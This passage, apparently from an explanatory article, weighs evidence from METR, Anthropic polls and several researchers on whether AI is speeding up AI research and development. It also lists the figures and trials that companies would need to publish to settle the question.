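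Anthropic's polls do not clearly show such a rise. Between March and October 2026, the reported gain tripled, from fourfold to twelvefold. The company's index rose by about 17 points over the same period, at a rate of 29 points a year, so each point corresponded to an increase of about 7% in the reported gain, slightly less than before. This is only a rough check, because it compares a staff survey with a set of emoji reactions and assumes that Anthropic's index has the same scale as Epoch AI's. Even so, the polls are among the most favourable evidence available, and they would have to show much faster growth to reach 15% per point.

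In their summary of the paper, two of its authors at METR write that an extended and rapid acceleration remains possible. They list many things that could end one early, such as shortages of data or computing power, but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

### Reading the doubling as evidence of an explosion

Cunningham and colleagues finished their paper in September, before METR published its assessment. Several forecasters have since revised their views. In August 2025, experts gave a median probability of 20%, and superforecasters 8%, that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. A doubling at one company by late 2026 is well above Greenblatt's forecast.

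Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that people might draw. He thinks the assessment is strong evidence that full automation of AI R&D will come soon, because AI is better at research than he realised and improving faster. He sees it as only moderate evidence that progress would go on accelerating afterwards on a fixed stock of chips. He breaks the loop into three stages:

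- **From capability to research labour.** A moderate rise in the index seems to have brought a large increase in effective labour, so this stage is much stronger than he had thought.
- **From labour to total research effort.** Progress roughly doubled without running into a shortage of computing power. This counts against economists who expected an early limit, but not against one that appears later.
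- **From research effort to capability.** Some of the acceleration came from progress getting easier, as it did when companies learned to train reasoning models. That suggests better returns to research.

Davidson points out that someone who doubts AI's role should become more confident about the last stage, because if extra labour didn't cause the speed-up, something must have made research more productive. That is true, but a single new training method may provide a large gain only once.

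Tadepalli's objection is most damaging to the middle stage. If Anthropic also bought much more computing power for experiments, its researchers never had to work with a fixed supply, so the doubling is weak evidence of how severe that limit would be. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic will probably keep hiring and buying chips during that year, so the finding doesn't show what would happen without new staff and chips. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind the finding.

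The graph in METR's main analysis has two straight lines, with the steeper one after October 2025. A self-sustaining acceleration would eventually produce a curve that keeps getting steeper. One year of data is too little to tell such a curve from a straight line, especially with so few models. Cotra and Mowshowitz both describe simple extrapolations in which AI reaches superintelligence or takes over its own development within about a year. These assume that the speed-up compounds, which the graph can't yet show.

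Steady progress at the higher pace for several years would still suggest that a company was getting a rapidly growing amount of research from AI, even if the line on the graph stayed straight. Suppose that r is 1 and that software efficiency and research effort both used to triple each year. If efficiency now rises ninefold a year, research effort must too. Hiring and new chips provide a threefold increase, so AI's contribution would have to triple every year to hold the new pace.

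### What companies would have to publish

Most of the uncertainty remains because companies haven't published figures they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask first for the growth of algorithmic efficiency, the share of technical advances that AI produces, and how companies divide R&D spending between people, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research. The spending figures would test Tadepalli's objection by showing how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from additional experiments.

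They also want staff numbers broken down by seniority and by role (researcher or engineer), and total R&D spending with a price index that each company would construct. Computing power gets cheaper every year while salaries don't, so a rise in spending alone doesn't show how much more research a company is doing.

For the weakest input, they propose a randomised trial that measures how much more productive researchers become with a more capable model. Past studies mostly compared people using AI with people working without it. A company could instead give some teams its newest model and others the previous one, then compare their results after a few months. If the two models were five points apart on the index, a gain of 15% a point would mean that the teams with the newer model produced about twice as much research, and a gain of 9% a point would mean about one and a half times as much.
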